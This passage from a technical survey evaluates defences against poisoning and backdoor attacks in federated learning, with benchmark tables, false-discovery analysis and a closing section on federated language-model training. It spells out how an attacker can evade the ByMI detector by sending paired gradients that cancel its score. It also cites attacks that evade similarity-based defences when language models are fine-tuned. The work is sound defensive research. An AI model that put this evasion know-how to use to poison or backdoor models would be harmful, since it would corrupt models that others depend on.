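*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives clear examples of the last problem. Its benchmark, FLPoison, runs 17 defences against 15 attacks. The table gives averages for handwritten digits over seven attacks that poison the training data, mostly to insert backdoors.

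| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.6% | 76.7% |
| Clipping to a fixed length | 91.5% | 75.6% |
| Geometric median | 94.8% | 62.5% |
| FLTrust | 94.2% | 18.8% |
| FLAME | 95.3% | 22.2% |
| SignGuard | 96.1% | 33.6% |

The geometric median has slightly higher accuracy than FLTrust, but the attacks succeed more than three times as often against the geometric median. Clipping has 91.5% accuracy but hardly reduces the attacks' success.

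A single combined score can hide the same thing. Zhang and colleagues rate defences against data poisoning by

(accuracy under attack) / (accuracy without attack) + 1 − (attack success)

with 2 as the best value. A model that keeps its full accuracy but always obeys the backdoor scores 1. So does a useless model with an accuracy of zero and no working backdoor. The two parts are more informative when listed separately.

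Test loss is easy to add and can reveal problems that accuracy misses. In one of García-Márquez and colleagues' runs without attackers, on non-IID handwritten digits, the loss under GeoMed fell to 0.73 but ended at 2.67, while average accuracy over the last ten rounds was only 1.6 points below its peak.

### When Byzantine workers are rare

A detector with a high detection rate and a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the workers it flags. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 workers are Byzantine, and that the server detects 95% of the Byzantine workers but also flags 5% of the honest ones. On average, it flags about 10 Byzantine workers and 50 honest ones.

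- Of the 10 Byzantine workers, it flags 9.5 on average.
- Of the 990 honest workers, it flags 49.5.
- Of the 59 flagged workers, 9.5 are Byzantine, or about 16%.

In general, if p is the Byzantine share, d the detection rate and q the false positive rate, the Byzantine share among the flagged workers is

p · d / ( p · d + (1 − p) · q )

| Byzantine workers | Byzantine share of those flagged |
|---|---|
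| 40% | 93% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A detector's flags are far more likely to be correct in an experiment where a fifth of the workers are Byzantine than in a population with few attackers. If only 1% of workers are Byzantine, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be correct.

The effect of false positives depends on what the server does with a flagged update. If it only excludes the update from that round, it loses 5% of the honest updates, which is harmless with IID data. If it expels a worker at the first flag, an honest worker has less than a 1% chance of lasting 100 rounds.

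Repeated flags are much better evidence than a single flag if honest workers' errors are independent from round to round. An honest worker then has about a one in 100 million chance of being flagged in at least 10 of 20 rounds, while a Byzantine worker that attacks every round will almost certainly be flagged that often. The errors are not independent when workers' data are non-IID.

### Setting a threshold by its false discovery rate

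The false discovery rate is the expected share of honest workers among those flagged, counted as zero when the server flags nobody. In the example above it is about 84%. An operator who intends to investigate or expel flagged workers may prefer to fix this rate, at 10% for instance, and let it determine the threshold. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ByMI*, present a method for doing so without knowing how many workers are Byzantine:

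1. Each worker splits its data at random into two halves and sends a gradient for each, g₁ and g₂.
2. The server computes a robust estimate m of the honest mean from the first gradients only.
3. It gives each worker the score W = ⟨g₁ − m, g₂ − m⟩, after putting the coordinates on a common scale.
4. It finds the smallest positive threshold ℓ for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −ℓ) / (number of scores at or above ℓ) ≤ α

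where α is the target rate, and flags every worker whose score is at least ℓ.

The score is the product of two lengths and a cosine. An honest worker differs from the mean only through noise, and the noise in its two halves is independent, so its score is about as likely to be negative as positive. A worker with corrupted data deviates in the same direction in both halves and gets a large positive score. The number of very negative scores therefore estimates how many honest workers have very positive ones. If 20 workers score above 5 and one scores below −5, the estimated false discovery rate at that threshold is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%.

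If honest scores are exactly symmetric around zero, the true rate is at most α, whatever the distribution of the noise. In practice, symmetry is only approximate because m contains errors. Qian and colleagues bound how far the rate can then exceed α, but their bound includes a term that grows at least as fast as √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of workers. For a million weights and 1,000 workers, √(d/n) is about 32. The theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it, so the method may still work for a model of this size, but the guarantee is of no use there.

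The experiments used a much smaller model, a classifier with 200 weights on top of features from a pretrained network. There were between 124 and 149 workers with IID data, and a tenth of them were Byzantine. α was 10%. The Byzantine workers either held distorted data or sent the honest average multiplied by −0.2. The table compares ByMI with a ranking by Krum scores in the first round of training.

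| Data and attack | False discoveries, ByMI | Detection rate, ByMI | False discoveries, Krum | Detection rate, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, distorted data | 6.8% | 98.1% | 27.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, distorted data | 5.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 59.4% |
| Digits, short reversed updates | 6.3% | 99.6% | 75.2% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, short reversed updates | 5.4% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 26.4% |

The comparison is slightly biased towards ByMI because the server flagged 1.2 times the true number of Byzantine workers when it used Krum scores, so even a perfect ranking would have had 17% false discoveries. A conventional statistical test with the same 10% target did worse, with false discovery rates between 54% and 89%, because it relied on an approximation of the distribution of honest gradients.

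When α is 10% and no scores are very negative, the fraction in step 4 of ByMI is one divided by the number of workers above the threshold. The server therefore flags either no workers or at least ten, so it cannot isolate a lone attacker.

The method also requires IID data, because an honest worker with unusual data deviates in the same direction in both halves, just as a corrupted one does.

A truly Byzantine worker can also evade ByMI, because it need not compute the two gradients honestly. To push the average by v, it can choose another vector w of the same length and send m + v + w and m + v − w. The two average to m + v, but the score is ‖v‖² − ‖w‖², which is zero. Qian and colleagues model Byzantine workers as workers with bad data and leave other kinds of attack to later work. ByMI is therefore better suited to finding faulty machines than to defending against an attacker who knows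 the rule.

### How many attackers to test with

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the usual experiments contain far too many attackers. In earlier work on untargeted attacks, attackers controlled 20% to 50% of the workers. For large networks of phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who can only tamper with the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who can replace its updates.

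They argue partly from cost, estimating that a phone costs about $25, not counting the work of breaking into its software. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker with access on that scale could probably make more money by stealing passwords.

Their experiments used between 1,000 and 34,000 workers, of whom the server drew 25 or 50 per round. At the realistic shares, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point when the server limited the length of updates, used the trimmed mean or used Krum's averaging variant. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of workers sending manipulated updates, accuracy fell by less than five points with the length limit and did not fall with the other two rules. They conclude that a simple length limit is enough to protect such systems against untargeted attacks.

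These results are better evidence about the threat than about any detector. With 50 workers per round, 500 rounds and a Byzantine share of 0.01%, the server receives an average of 2.5 false updates over the whole of training. The average is the same in the CIFAR-10 setting, which has 25 workers per round and 1,000 rounds. A detector that missed all of these updates might do almost as well as one that caught them all, provided something limited the updates' length.

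With so few attacks, the outcome also depends on when they happen. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the damage under plain averaging. Its introduction reports the ten-point loss on handwritten characters mentioned earlier, but its detailed results show a loss of about two points.

There are also good reasons to test with many attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts, which may be impossible in an open training run. They study only untargeted attacks, and a backdoor can require fewer workers. Many workers can also become faulty without anyone paying to control them. For example, a software update that introduces an error on one model of phone may make every worker with that phone Byzantine on the same day. In a group of ten hospitals, one compromised member is 10% of the group, although Shejwalkar and colleagues think such a break-in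 is unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems.

An evaluation needs runs with few attackers, to estimate the likely damage and the burden of false alarms, and runs with many, to find where the detector fails. An operator can't assume that a detection rate measured with many attackers also holds with few, because a large share of attackers also shifts medians, clusters and other thresholds that depend on the workers' updates.

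The ranking of methods can change with the share of Byzantine workers. When 10% of workers were Byzantine, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on handwritten characters than a simple limit on the L2 norm of updates, even though the trimmed mean's theoretical guarantees cover that share.

### The same attacks for every defence

FLPoison lets researchers compare length-only, direction-only and combined defences that their designers had tested separately. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Every worker took part in every round. The table gives average accuracy over eight attacks that manipulate updates directly, including random vectors, reversed gradients, the small shift from *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max. Workers sent single gradients except in the last column, where they took several local steps.

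| Defence | Digits, IID | Digits, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID, local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| Clipping (length) | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| FoolsGold (direction) | 85.1% | 81.1% | did not run | did not run | did not run |
| SignGuard (length and signs) | 72.2% | 54.7% | 71.8% | 44.5% | 72.8% |
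| FLAME (direction, then length) | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% | 68.0% |
| FLTrust (both, with clean data) | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% | 70.8% |

With IID data on CIFAR-10, all three combined defences beat clipping alone. With non-IID data and single gradients, where honest workers differ most, only FLTrust does. FLAME does no better than the plain average, and SignGuard does worse.

This is a large change from SignGuard's own IID experiments, where accuracy stayed close to the level without an attack. The number of local steps matters just as much, since SignGuard's accuracy rises from 44.5% to 72.8% when workers take several local steps instead of one. Local steps make honest updates more alike, which should help any method that looks for the largest cluster. Zhang and colleagues don't report detection or false positive rates, so the lost accuracy could come from missed attackers,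 rejected honest workers or both.

FoolsGold's rank was even less stable. On non-IID digits it came second when workers sent single gradients, but with local steps it dropped to 41.5%, against 56.5% for the plain average. On CIFAR-10 it stopped with errors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to settings that did not suit the data. DnC, the spectral filter that did poorly against most attacks in Xu and colleagues' non-IID tests, was the best defence on non-IID CIFAR-10 with local steps, at 75.4%, but reached only 52.3% with single gradients.

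FLTrust's lead depends on its server having clean data from the same distribution as the workers' data, an advantage the others lack. FLTrust's own tests showed that it weakens quickly when the clean data are skewed, but FLPoison does not repeat that experiment.

The pattern for poisoned training data is similar. On digits with single gradients, the attacks' average success rate rose from 10.0% with IID data to 54.9% with non-IID data against SignGuard, and from 11.8% to 30.3% against FLAME. It stayed at about 20% against FLTrust. Against FoolsGold it fell from 58.4% to 21.7%, as expected, since FoolsGold assumes that honest workers have different data.

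Averages over attacks also hide the worst case. A defence with 95% accuracy under six attacks and 10% under two others averages 74%, which suggests moderate damage from every attack, but an attacker would choose one of the two that reduce accuracy to 10%. The benchmark also omits the last step in evaluating combined detectors, because its attacks were not designed to exploit a length threshold and a cosine threshold together.

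### Language models

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and Covenant-72B has roughly 6,000 times as many. The language models in the FedLNS experiments were small, and the experiments measured neither length nor cosine. Some reason for caution comes from federated fine-tuning, in which workers adapt an existing language model to their own data. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that lowered accuracy by up to 26% while evading defences based on distance and similarity.

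Covenant-72B shows that a run with untrusted volunteers can finish when the server rescales updates relative to their median length. But the operator does not know which volunteers, if any, were Byzantine, so nobody can calculate a detection rate or a false positive rate to measure how well this protection works.

An operator could obtain both by saving the updates from a few rounds, adding false ones and running the detector on the mixture. This requires no further training, so it is feasible even when a full run with attackers is not. Storage is the main demand, since an uncompressed update for 72 billion weights takes 288 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. The saved updates should come from both early and late rounds. Some might already be false, which would distort the false positive rate, so at least some should come from machines that the operator controls. Because this method only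 tests detection in single rounds, measuring the damage from a small shift that attackers repeat for thousands of rounds still requires training a model under attack.
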